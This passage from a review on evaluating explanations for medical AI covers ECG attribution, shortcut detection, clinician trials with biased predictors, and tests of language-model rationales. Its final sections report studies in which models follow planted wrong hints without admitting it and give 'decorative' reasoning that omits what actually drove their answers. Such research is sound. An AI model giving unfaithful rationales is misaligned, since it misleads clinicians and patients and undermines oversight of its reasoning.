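Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the network's output among its inputs by working backwards through the layers. It did almost perfectly on the bundle branch blocks, where the guideline's region is the spike, and far worse than random on ischaemia, where the region is a flat stretch beside the spike. Much of this pattern arises because several methods multiply the gradient by the height of the tracing or by its distance from a baseline, which favours tall parts of the heartbeat whatever the network has learned. For integrated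 gradients, the average correlation between the size of the attribution and the height of the tracing was 0.69.

The SIGN variant reduces this bias by using only whether the tracing is above or below zero, not how far. All three methods with this change beat random attribution on every condition. Nine of the 13 methods did worse than random on at least one condition, and 12 of the 13 did worst on ischaemia. Removing the bias is not enough, because plain gradients barely followed the height of the tracing but still did slightly worse than random on ischaemia.

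A developer who tested LRP only on bundle branch block would have approved it. Looking at single heartbeats would not have helped much either, because one odd heatmap could be peculiar to that patient. Gumpfer and colleagues therefore rank methods by their performance on their worst condition instead of their average across conditions. The ranking held when they slightly moved the boundaries of the guideline's regions.

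### Mismatches and matches can mislead

A heatmap may not match an expert's outline because it is wrong about the predictor, or because it correctly shows that the predictor used the wrong evidence. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, therefore distinguish between testing whether changing the highlighted region changes the prediction and testing whether the explanation makes sense to a pathologist, and an explanation can pass either test and fail the other.

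Suppose a heatmap for a prostate cancer prediction highlights the edge of the microscope slide. Any pathologist would reject it, and its overlap with the pathologist's outline would be zero whether the predictor or the heatmap was wrong. Covering the edge helps distinguish the two cases. If the cancer score then drops sharply, the predictor is probably at fault. If the score doesn't change, the heatmap is probably wrong.

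Clinicians' ratings have the same ambiguity. For *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray network, clinicians reviewed heatmaps for 100 correctly classified X-rays and gave the heatmaps an average plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5. They noted that nine of the heatmaps visibly highlighted artefacts in the image. In those nine cases, the network may have relied on the artefacts to classify the X-ray correctly, or the heatmap may have misrepresented what the network relied on.

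A good match with expert annotations can be just as misleading. A predictor might use a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray while the heatmap highlights the lungs because they have strong outlines. Or it might use both the tumour and the label, but only the tumour might be bright enough on the heatmap to pass the cut-off.

Gumpfer and colleagues deal with part of this problem by applying every method to the same network, so differences between networks cannot explain why LRP put 4.6% of its attribution in the ST segment and the SIGN variant put 63.8% there. The comparison still does not show which method is more faithful, because the network might use the spike to detect ischaemia. They state that they tested plausibility, not faithfulness. If all the methods had agreed on a region outside the guideline, they could not have distinguished a fault in the network from a bias common to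 all the methods.

### Finding shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no medical connection with the disease, such as a hospital's label on an X-ray. The best-known medical example comes from the COVID-19 predictors that Grote describes, which DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) examined in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Early in the pandemic, developers often took all their COVID-19 X-rays from one collection and all their other X-rays from another. A network could then get nearly every answer right by recognising which collection an image came from.

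DeGrave and colleagues trained networks the same way as the published ones. According to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), the networks did well on unused images from the original data, but their accuracy fell by half on images meant to represent new hospitals. To find the cause, the researchers used saliency maps and generative adversarial networks, which can produce altered images. The saliency maps often highlighted text markers, the corners of the image or the patient's diaphragm, either as well as the lungs or instead of them.

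Explanations were clearly useful here, but external validation had already shown that something was wrong. The researchers also had a good idea of what to look for because they knew how developers had assembled the data. Scale mattered too. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the researchers audited hundreds of models and classified thousands of X-rays. Janizek told the Allen School that a system might seem to work well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems only become clear over many images.

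Shortcuts that nobody suspects are much harder to find. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this by building networks with faults they had chosen. For instance, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, then trained a network to sort X-rays by bone age. They also used stripes and blurred backgrounds, and ran tests on knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They counted a network as having learned the shortcut if adding the tag, stripes or blur to images from other categories switched its answer to the linked category more than 85% of the time.

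When the researchers knew the shortcut and looked at images that contained it, feature attributions could pick out the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur. When they looked only at ordinary images, no method could reliably distinguish a faulty network from a normal one. This is expected for heatmaps, because an X-ray without a tag has no tag to highlight. Attributions also gave false alarms, wrongly indicating that a normal network depended on a shortcut. A highlighted label therefore justifies further investigation but does not prove that the network is faulty.

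Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for use. None of the three kinds of explanation helped people who had not been warned about shortcuts. Only one kind helped people who had been warned, and only when the shortcut was visible. That kind measures how much a network depends on a concept the user names, so the user must already suspect the right concept. The participants were not doctors judging medical images, but medical training would not necessarily make a faint blur easier to notice.

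Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, disagree with part of this conclusion. For each shortcut, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks on pictures of simple shapes, then trained a classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of network had produced it. With heatmaps, the classifier was right 80% of the time when the shortcut was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for random noise, compared with 50% for guessing. It also did well on images without the shortcut, if they belonged to the category linked with it.

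Heatmaps can therefore contain information about a shortcut that people often cannot see in them. A hospital would struggle to use this, though, because the classifier had learned from dozens of networks with exactly the same fault, and someone who doesn't know what the shortcut is cannot create those examples.

### What agreement with experts can establish

Expert outlines are the right reference when a manufacturer claims that its product shows where a disease is. Some cleared devices mark these locations, and for them IoU and hit rate test the claim directly, regardless of how the software produces the marks. Agreement with experts is much weaker evidence for a claim about why the predictor gave its score. Testing that claim also requires changing the highlighted evidence and measuring the effect on the score.

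Developers could test whether a faulty predictor's heatmaps would match the outlines equally well by training a second network with a deliberate shortcut, as Adebayo and colleagues did, and having the same experts score its heatmaps. If these match the outlines almost as well as the real predictor's heatmaps, a good match is little evidence that the real predictor is sound. The test covers only the shortcuts developers think of.

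Expert agreement is least useful for predictors that use signals doctors do not know. Researchers have trained networks to detect anaemia from photographs of the retina and to predict long-term mortality from chest X-rays. An ophthalmologist has no established sign of anaemia to outline on the photograph, so a poor match with familiar lesions would not show that a heatmap is wrong. A heatmap centred on the blood vessels might look sensible, but that would be little evidence that it is right.

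Developers of such a device can treat the heatmap as a hypothesis and test it by obscuring the highlighted region and checking whether the score changes. They can then test the predictor at hospitals with different cameras and patients. If the network has learned a quirk of one camera, its accuracy should fall at those hospitals, whereas a real sign of anaemia should remain useful. Good results at a new hospital are less reassuring if the hospital uses the same camera, because the quirk would be there too.

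## Experiments with clinicians

An explanation helps only if clinicians notice it, understand it and make better decisions because of it. Even one that passes every computational test and agrees with medical knowledge may not help. Researchers therefore test explanations by asking clinicians to judge cases with and without them.

### Isolating the explanation's effect

Many experiments never show clinicians the prediction on its own. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (2026), 20 physicians judged whether lung cancer patients' disease would be controlled, first unaided and then with a predictor's output and SHAP values shown together. Their accuracy rose from 57% to 65%, but the prediction alone might have produced the whole gain.

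Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, recommend comparing people's performance with and without explanations while keeping the predictions the same. If researchers randomly assign clinicians to see the predictions with or without explanations, any systematic difference between the groups' decisions comes from the explanations. Researchers can also show every clinician both versions, which takes fewer people. They then have to vary the order, because clinicians may do better the second time they see a case even without an explanation.

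*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested explanations only with correct advice. A participant who agreed with all of it would get a perfect score, so the design cannot distinguish better judgement from blind agreement. An experiment needs some wrong predictions to do that. It also needs some correct predictions with wrong explanations, to test whether a bad explanation leads people to reject good advice. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study by Eiband and colleagues in which explanations with no real content produced about as much self-reported trust as genuine ones. Without a group that receives such empty explanations, researchers cannot tell whether the content of an explanation matters or only its presence.

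### Measuring appropriate reliance

Measuring only the accuracy of clinicians' decisions can hide a harmful change in their behaviour. Suppose a sepsis predictor is right for 80 of 100 patients. Without explanations, nurses follow 60 of the 80 correct predictions and overrule 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so they make 70 correct decisions. With explanations, they follow 72 of the correct predictions but overrule only 5 of the wrong ones, for a total of 77. Their accuracy has risen by 7 percentage points, but they now catch half as many of the predictor's mistakes.

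Researchers therefore need to report two rates: how often clinicians follow correct predictions and how often they overrule wrong ones. For a yes-or-no decision, the change in accuracy is

a × (change in the first rate) + (1 − a) × (change in the second rate)

where a is the share of predictions that are correct. In the example, that is 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 25 = 7 points. If the predictor were right only 60% of the time and the nurses reacted in the same way, accuracy would fall by 1 point. The same explanation can therefore help at one hospital and do harm at another where the predictor is weaker.

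The nurses in this example show automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice instead of checking the evidence. A questionnaire about trust would not reveal this bias, because their trust would rise for right and wrong predictions alike. Stan and colleagues also want researchers to record the time and mental effort that explanations take.

### Heatmaps for a biased predictor

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment that includes bad predictions. The researchers recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states and showed them vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each vignette was a short description with the patient's symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinicians judged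 how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

Each clinician began with two vignettes without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They then reviewed six vignettes with AI predictions, three made by a standard predictor and three by a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. The ninth vignette included advice from a hypothetical colleague.

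| What clinicians saw | Change from baseline, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard predictor | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard predictor with heatmap | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased predictor | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased predictor with heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy far more than the standard ones raised it. The Hospitalist, a medical magazine, reports that most of the loss was in specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed conditions the patients did not have.

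The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, well away from the lungs, which should have been a strong warning. An explanation ought to be most useful in a case like this, when the prediction is wrong but the explanation is broadly accurate. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice this and stop relying on the predictions.

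Adding heatmaps to the biased predictions recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The interval excludes a full recovery but not a useful partial one. If it narrows with sample size in the usual way, distinguishing an effect of 2.3 points from zero would require more than 2,000 clinicians.

A clinician shown a heatmap over the bones has to look at it, realise that bones are irrelevant to pneumonia, conclude that the prediction is unreliable and then make the diagnosis themselves. Even then, they are only as accurate as they were at baseline, when they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

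### Heatmaps for lung lesions

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, found a clearer benefit. They asked 113 US radiologists whether each of 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion. All the radiologists saw a score from the same predictor, and about half, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on X-rays with and without lesions, was 79.1% without heatmaps and 83.8% with them, a difference of 4.7 points (confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3).

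Both groups of radiologists detected 90.4% of the lesions, so the heatmaps did not help them find more. The whole gain came from the 43 X-rays without a lesion. Based on the published figures, the share of these correctly cleared rose from about 68% to 77%. This is a benefit because a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary CT scan.

The reliance figures are less encouraging. Radiologists with heatmaps followed 82.1% of the correct predictions, compared with 72.4% for those without, but they overruled only 50.8% of the wrong ones, compared with 57.7%. Senoner and colleagues nonetheless conclude that experts with explanations were more likely to overrule wrong predictions, and Hatherley and colleagues quote that sentence in their defence of post hoc explanations. The conclusion holds only for the paper's other experiment, in which 48 Siemens factory workers inspected circuit boards. They overruled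 96.9% of the wrong predictions with heatmaps and 86.4% without.

The experiment included too few wrong predictions to show much about how people handle them, so it does not prove that the heatmaps made radiologists less critical. The predictor's published accuracy implies that it was wrong on only five of the 50 X-rays, so the gap between the groups amounts to about a third of an X-ray per radiologist. The experiment does show how accuracy can improve without radiologists catching more errors. Because the predictor was right on 90% of the X-rays, following it more often was a good strategy overall.

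### Arrows on X-rays and descriptions of moles

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the effect of explanations depends on a doctor's expertise. The researchers gave 106 radiologists and 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Each doctor saw half of the X-rays with arrows pointing to the evidence. A senior radiologist had prepared all of the advice, including the arrows, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

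The analysis covered six of the cases. Arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 points among the non-radiologists, which was statistically significant, and by 3.4 points among the radiologists, which was not. The two effects are fairly close, and the regression did not test whether they differed, so the results do not show that arrows help only non-radiologists. The radiologists also had less room to improve, and the arrows seemed to help them more on the hardest case.

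A larger problem is that the advice was always correct, so the researchers counted any answer that agreed with it as accurate. The arrows may have helped doctors see the abnormality, or they may only have made the advice more persuasive. In the team's earlier experiment with the same cases, participants often failed to reject wrong advice. The arrows were also perfect explanations rather than ones produced by software. A heatmap that missed the abnormality might have had the opposite effect.

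*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller et al., 2025) describes a network that marks regions of a skin lesion and names the features that dermatologists use to tell a melanoma from a harmless mole. The network learned these features from dermatologists' annotations, so its explanations are built in rather than added post hoc. In a test, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images with the prediction alone, then diagnosed the same images with the explanation as well. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. It improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

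A gain of 2.8 percentage points on 16 images is about half an image per dermatologist. Some of the gain may be due to seeing the images again, because the explanations always came in the second phase. Eye tracking also showed that dermatologists' eyes fixed on more points when they disagreed with the system. Disagreeing seems to take effort, which may help explain why tired or busy clinicians go along with a prediction.

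### When explanations add little

Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which people, mostly clinicians, evaluated explanations. The more careful experiments often found that heatmaps added little benefit beyond the prediction alone. In a 2024 study by Jin and colleagues, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with a prediction and 88.5% with a prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes the neurosurgeons made to their answers after seeing the heatmaps were mistakes. SmoothGrad had given mixed results in the computational tests of faithfulness on brain scans, so these findings may reflect that method more than heatmaps in general.

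Din and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Rezaeian and colleagues in which 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer with increasingly elaborate displays, from a confidence score to maps of the tumour's location. Compared with the simplest display, the elaborate ones were harder to understand and led to lower accuracy, while trust did not change. In another 2025 study, Bergomi and colleagues asked ten clinicians to compare explanations, including SHAP. The clinicians agreed with the predictor 86% of the time, even though the researchers had deliberately included cases it misclassified.

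Heatmaps have also done little to protect clinicians from wrong AI advice. In a study by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions while reading mammograms, and neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical details reduced their reliance on incorrect suggestions. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so faulty explanation software cannot be the reason. An eye-tracking study by Nagendran and colleagues suggests a different reason, since physicians looked at explanations no more when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

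Din and colleagues see more promise in explanations that make clinicians compare alternatives. Cabitza and colleagues showed 16 readers similar past cases, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In a later experiment with ten clinicians, they presented the evidence for and against a diagnosis side by side, which improved accuracy and how well the clinicians' trust matched the system's reliability. These small studies from one team need repeating elsewhere.

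The review's strongest evidence for counterfactual explanations comes from a randomised experiment with 118 people who, as Din and colleagues acknowledge, were not medical experts. Mertes and colleagues found that counterfactual versions of an X-ray beat LIME and another heatmap method on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But a layperson's satisfaction with an altered X-ray is very weak evidence of what a radiologist would do with it.

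### Trust is not performance

Researchers often ask clinicians whether an explanation makes them trust a system more, and the answers vary. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026) cites Rosenbacke and colleagues' review of ten studies. Five found that explanations increased clinicians' trust, three found no significant effect, and two found that explanations could raise or lower trust, depending on how complex and coherent they were.

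More trust is an improvement only if clinicians trusted the predictor too little before. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that explanations increased dermatologists' confidence in their own diagnoses and their trust in the system. More confidence in a wrong diagnosis leaves both the dermatologist and the patient worse off. Din and colleagues cite a small study by Gallée and colleagues in which explanations raised confidence in both correct and incorrect predictions.

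Din and colleagues counted how many of their 51 studies measured each outcome directly and how many of those reported a positive effect.

| Outcome | Studies measuring it directly | Positive results |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 |
| Safety, including automation bias | 6 | 2 |

By this count, researchers measured trust about as often as diagnostic decisions. They rarely measured whether explanations protect against the predictor's mistakes, and the results on that question were the worst. Both positive safety results came from Cabitza and colleagues' special designs. In a separate classification, Din and colleagues found that 21 of the studies collected only opinions or visual checks and never tested whether explanations changed a diagnosis. The two counts are slightly inconsistent,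 since removing those 21 leaves 30 studies, not 34.

The 23 positive results for diagnostic decisions also overstate what explanations achieved, because the review includes comparisons with clinicians who had no AI. For example, it lists the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as a positive effect, although 5.2 of those 6 points came from the prediction rather than the explanation. The median study had only ten participants, and the reviewers rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias.

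In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 15 German cardiovascular professionals about three explanations of the same heart failure prediction. Most preferred SHAP because its chart was easy to read. They liked counterfactuals for suggesting what to do, but found Anchors, a method that produces if-then rules, too superficial. These preferences are useful for designing a display, and Haas and colleagues propose a quick overview with optional detail. However, the preferences don't show that SHAP leads to better decisions. The clinicians in Bergomi and colleagues' study also preferred SHAP, and they followed the predictor 86% of the time.

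Din and colleagues describe a study of 27 ophthalmologists who often thought they had understood an explanation better than they had. These mistakes would have raised the explanation's score on a measure of satisfaction.

### Why the results conflict

The table shows how much accuracy changed when researchers added an explanation to the same prediction or advice. The figure for Jabbour and colleagues' standard predictor is the difference between their two published gains.

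| Experiment | Participants | Explanation | Predictions or advice | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 hospital clinicians | Heatmap | Standard predictor | +1.5 |
| Jabbour and colleagues | The same clinicians | Heatmap | Biased predictor | +2.3, not significant |
| Senoner and colleagues | 113 radiologists | Heatmap | 90% correct | +4.7 |
| Gaube and colleagues | 117 non-radiologists | Arrows drawn by a radiologist | All correct | +5.7 |
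| Gaube and colleagues | 106 radiologists | Arrows drawn by a radiologist | All correct | +3.4, not significant |
| Chanda and colleagues (2025) | 76 dermatologists | Marked regions and text | Some wrong | +2.8 |
| Jin and colleagues (2024) | 35 neurosurgeons | Heatmap | Some wrong | +0.8, not significant |

The results conflict less than they appear to. Senoner and colleagues' interval runs from 1.1 to 8.3 points, and Jabbour and colleagues' interval for the biased predictor runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so a true effect of 3 points would fit both. One team reports a success and the other a failure partly because only the first interval excludes zero.

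Some of the differences are probably real, and the task is a likely cause. To find a lung lesion, a radiologist has to search an image for something small. A heatmap shows the location of a possible lesion detected by the predictor, so the radiologist can check that spot. This would explain why heatmaps reduced false alarms. But to work out why a patient is struggling to breathe, a doctor has to combine the history, blood tests and X-ray. Pneumonia and heart failure can both affect the lungs, so a bright patch there does not show which one is the cause.

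Less experienced doctors could benefit more or less than experts from an arrow, because they have more to learn from it but are less able to recognise a misleading one. Gaube and colleagues could measure only the benefit, because all their arrows were correct. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study were not radiologists, and according to The Hospitalist, other clinicians might have understood the heatmaps better.

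The predictor's accuracy matters because explanations often increase agreement with it. By the formula above, if radiologists always reacted to heatmaps as they did in Senoner and colleagues' experiment, heatmaps would raise ordinary accuracy with any predictor that was right more than about 42% of the time. With a 90% accurate predictor, the gain would be about 8 points. But people may react differently to a worse predictor. Senoner and colleagues suggest that an earlier study found a smaller benefit because its biased predictions had reduced participants' trust. The study they describe matches Jabbour and colleagues' in its design and 1.5-point gain.

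The interface can determine whether clinicians use an explanation. Gaube and colleagues' arrows appeared automatically when a doctor opened the image, but Chanda and colleagues' 2024 paper describes a large earlier study of skin images in which participants mostly ignored the explanations. If clinicians don't look at an explanation, its measured effect will be close to zero however good it is. Written rationales from language models need separate experiments because their fluent wording adds another variable.

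These differences do not show how clinicians respond to a correct prediction with a wrong explanation, because Jabbour, Senoner, Gaube and their colleagues did not deliberately pair the two. In the example of 1,000 patients, their experiments therefore cannot show how many of the 180 patients with a correct prediction and a misleading explanation would come to harm. A researcher could test this fairly cheaply by swapping the heatmaps of some correctly classified X-rays with those of other patients.

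### From vignettes to live care

Vignettes let researchers show hundreds of clinicians the same patients with known diagnoses, and include dangerous errors without hurting anyone. But Gaube and colleagues point out that participants know their answers will not affect a real patient, which may change how much they rely on advice. Senoner and colleagues paid their radiologists regardless of performance, and the radiologists spent about ten seconds on each X-ray. Doctors on a ward might be more careful or more rushed.

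The mix of cases is also artificial. Half of Jabbour and colleagues' AI vignettes came from a biased predictor, while a hospital that had validated its predictor would hope for far fewer errors. Rare errors may be harder to catch because clinicians get used to the system being right. But a doctor who uses one system for months may learn where it tends to fail. Din and colleagues found no study that followed clinicians long enough to find out.

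Four of the 51 studies in their review took place in real or nearly real clinical work, and the results were mixed. In a study by Carlile and colleagues, 45 physicians in an emergency department used a COVID-19 pneumonia predictor with Grad-CAM heatmaps. The predictor was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. Liu and colleagues reported a significant improvement in grading narrowed neck arteries at three centres. As the review describes them, neither study separates the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction.

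Din and colleagues report that there are no randomised controlled trials in this field. Their review covers only medical images and studies published up to November 2025, and it does not include the experiments by Jabbour, Senoner or Chanda and their colleagues. The Jabbour and Senoner experiments randomised clinicians to see an explanation or not, but used stored cases. The review cannot show whether anyone has since randomised explanations in live care.

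Such a trial would be possible for sepsis. Every nurse would see the score, and the hospital would choose at random which wards also saw the list of reasons. Randomising by patient would be easier, because the software could switch the list on and off, but nurses might apply what they learned from one patient's list to the next patient. Researchers would record how quickly patients with sepsis got treatment and how many patients without it got unnecessary antibiotics. They would need many wards, since an effect of a few percentage points on decisions would probably produce an even smaller change in deaths.

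## Tests of written rationales and citations from language models

Suppose a doctor describes the sepsis patient to a large language model, a system trained to generate text, and asks for a diagnosis. The model replies that sepsis is likely because the lactate is 4.2. It adds that high lactate in sepsis goes with a higher risk of death, and links to a journal article. The same system produced both the diagnosis and the reasons, so there is no separate explanation model.

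Many language models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, which is called chain of thought. A model generates each word from the words before it, so this text can influence the answer, whereas a SHAP list calculated afterwards cannot. But a model trained on millions of human explanations can also write a convincing argument for an answer it reached in some other way. A doctor may take a clear, well-organised paragraph from the model as a sign of careful thought, because it usually is one when a colleague writes it.

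The reply makes three claims: the statements about lactate are medically correct, the lactate led the model to answer "sepsis", and the article supports the statement about risk. Each claim needs its own test because any one can be false while the other two are true.

### Grading the medical content

Experts can check whether a rationale is medically correct by reading it. In *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, experts count the reasoning steps a question requires, then count how many of those steps appear in the model's rationale. A rationale with four of five required steps would score 0.8.

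In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate replies from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 health questions from a public Reddit forum. The physicians rated ChatGPT-5 highest for accuracy and completeness and lowest for potential harm, while the laypeople rated all three models about equally well. The physicians' scores measure only plausibility, as expert ratings of heatmaps do, although the paper treats them as assessments of faithfulness.

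A correct answer does not prove that the explanation is faithful either. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) warns that a model may answer a clinical question correctly while citing findings that did not determine its answer.

### Removing a fact from a vignette

To find out whether a model's stated reasons caused its answer, researchers have to change something and run the model again. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) call an explanation faithful if the facts it cites are the ones that affect the answer. They tested three models on 30 questions from MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice medical licensing exam questions.

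One question describes a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice, with a blood pressure of 88/55 and a pulse of 55. At the hospital she is alert and oriented, insists that she is fat, and refuses fluids and meals. The question asks for the best long-term treatment, and the options include cognitive behavioural therapy and in-patient psychiatric care. The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model the question 50 times, recording its answers and the facts its explanations give as reasons.
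2. Have another language model, GPT-4o, rewrite the question without one fact, such as the patient's mental status on arrival.
3. Ask the new question 50 times and measure how far the answers have shifted.
4. Repeat this for every fact, then compare the size of each shift with how often the explanations cite that fact.

The effect of removing a fact is the sum of q × ln(q/p) over all the answers, where p is the share of responses that chose a given answer before the removal and q is the share afterwards. The effect is zero if the shares stay the same, and about 0.32 if an even split between two answers moves to 88% and 12%. Matton and colleagues steadied their estimates with a statistical model that pools similar facts across questions. The table gives the results for three of the facts.

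| Fact | Effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Cited by Claude | Effect on GPT-4o | Cited by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% | 0.04 | 10% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% | 0.04 | 40% |
| Refusal of treatment | 0.10 | 96% | 0.02 | 44% |

Claude's explanations never cited the fact with the largest effect on its answers. A doctor would find nothing odd in them, because low blood pressure and refusing food are sensible things to mention. GPT-4o's results are much less informative, because removing any of the three facts hardly changed its answers.

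The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between effects and citations across its facts, so a perfect score is 1. Claude scored −0.27 on this question, with a 90% interval from −0.75 to 0.22. Over all 30 questions, the scores were 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The intervals overlap too much to rank the models, but all three exclude zero, so the explanations reflected the facts' effects on the answers to some extent.

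A vignette with one finding missing still reads like an ordinary vignette, so this method avoids the unnatural inputs of deletion tests on images. But GPT-4o sometimes made mistakes in its edits, and Matton and colleagues acknowledge that the test can fail when facts are correlated. For example, the woman's belief that she is fat and her refusal of meals both suggest an eating disorder, so removing one may change little because the other remains.

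### Adding a wrong hint

When researchers add a hint to a question, they know in advance what is likely to change the answer. Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each of 100 MedQA questions stating that a particular wrong option was correct, then searched the explanations for any mention of the hint.

| Model | Accuracy without hint | Accuracy with wrong hint | Chose the hinted option | Mentioned the hint |
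|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 27% | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 17% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 15% | 85% | Almost never |

An explanation is unfaithful if it argues for the wrong option on medical grounds and leaves out the hint. Following the hint is not itself unfaithful, and a model trained to follow instructions might be expected to do so. The search for mentions of the hint used fixed word patterns and may have missed subtle mentions, but that is unlikely to explain a rate near zero. A doctor who writes "I think this is viral, do you agree?" may be giving a model a similar hint, although the experiment used only blunt ones.

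Afolabi and colleagues also blanked out the passages of the question that each reasoning step quoted, one at a time. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer, which they interpret as a sign that many of the steps did not influence it. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that this test cannot distinguish an unnecessary step from one that repeats information still in the text.

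Afolabi and colleagues' figures do not support their further conclusion that removals helped more often than they harmed. They compare the share of removals that corrected a wrong answer with the share that made a right answer wrong, but ChatGPT-5 had only 8 wrong answers and 92 right ones. Overall, accuracy fell slightly for all three models.

### Editing clinical facts

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, ran a much larger test, with 14 models, four collections of medical questions and about 364,000 generated answers. In the questions, they reversed the severity of a condition, negated a finding, or changed the patient's age or sex. They changed one question about preventing acute mountain sickness to ask about chronic mountain sickness. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, still wrote about the acute form and gave the same drug as its answer.

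For 72.9% of such edits, the rationale did not mention the change and the answer stayed the same. This is the average for 11 openly available models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, whose individual rates ranged from 26% to 96%. The researchers could not calculate the rate for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini or Claude Haiku 4.5 because they had saved only those models' answers.

The figure is less serious than it sounds, because two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found the original answer still defensible for 98.5% of them. The answer therefore usually did not need to change, and under Matton and colleagues' definition, a rationale that omits a fact with no effect on the answer is faithful. The mountain sickness case is more serious because the rationale described a condition that was no longer in the question.

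Two other results are better evidence that the rationales had little influence. When Xu and colleagues cut or altered a rationale and had the model continue from the damaged version, the median change in accuracy across the 14 models was about zero, although the models could still read the question and may have solved it again. Nine of the models were no more accurate when asked for step-by-step reasoning than when asked for the answer alone. Xu and colleagues call the rationales "decorative", meaning that the text did not determine the answer, but they do not claim that it misdescribed what did. All the questions were multiple-choice, and written reasoning may matter more when a model has to work out a diagnosis without a list of options.

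### Checking citations

Citations are easier to test than written rationales because the evidence is outside the model. They also affect how doctors see an answer. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, doctors in the United States and the Netherlands told interviewers that checking a model's references gave them a sense of security.

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. A real trial in adults might support a statement about a drug and still be a poor basis for treating a child.

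*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reports that 49% of the model's references for orthopaedic guidelines were correct in every detail when graders compared them with the records in PubMed, the main index of medical research. The paper calls this figure an upper bound on reliability because nobody checked whether the articles supported the recommendations. Reliability could be higher, though, because a reference with a small typing error counted as wrong even if it led to a suitable article.

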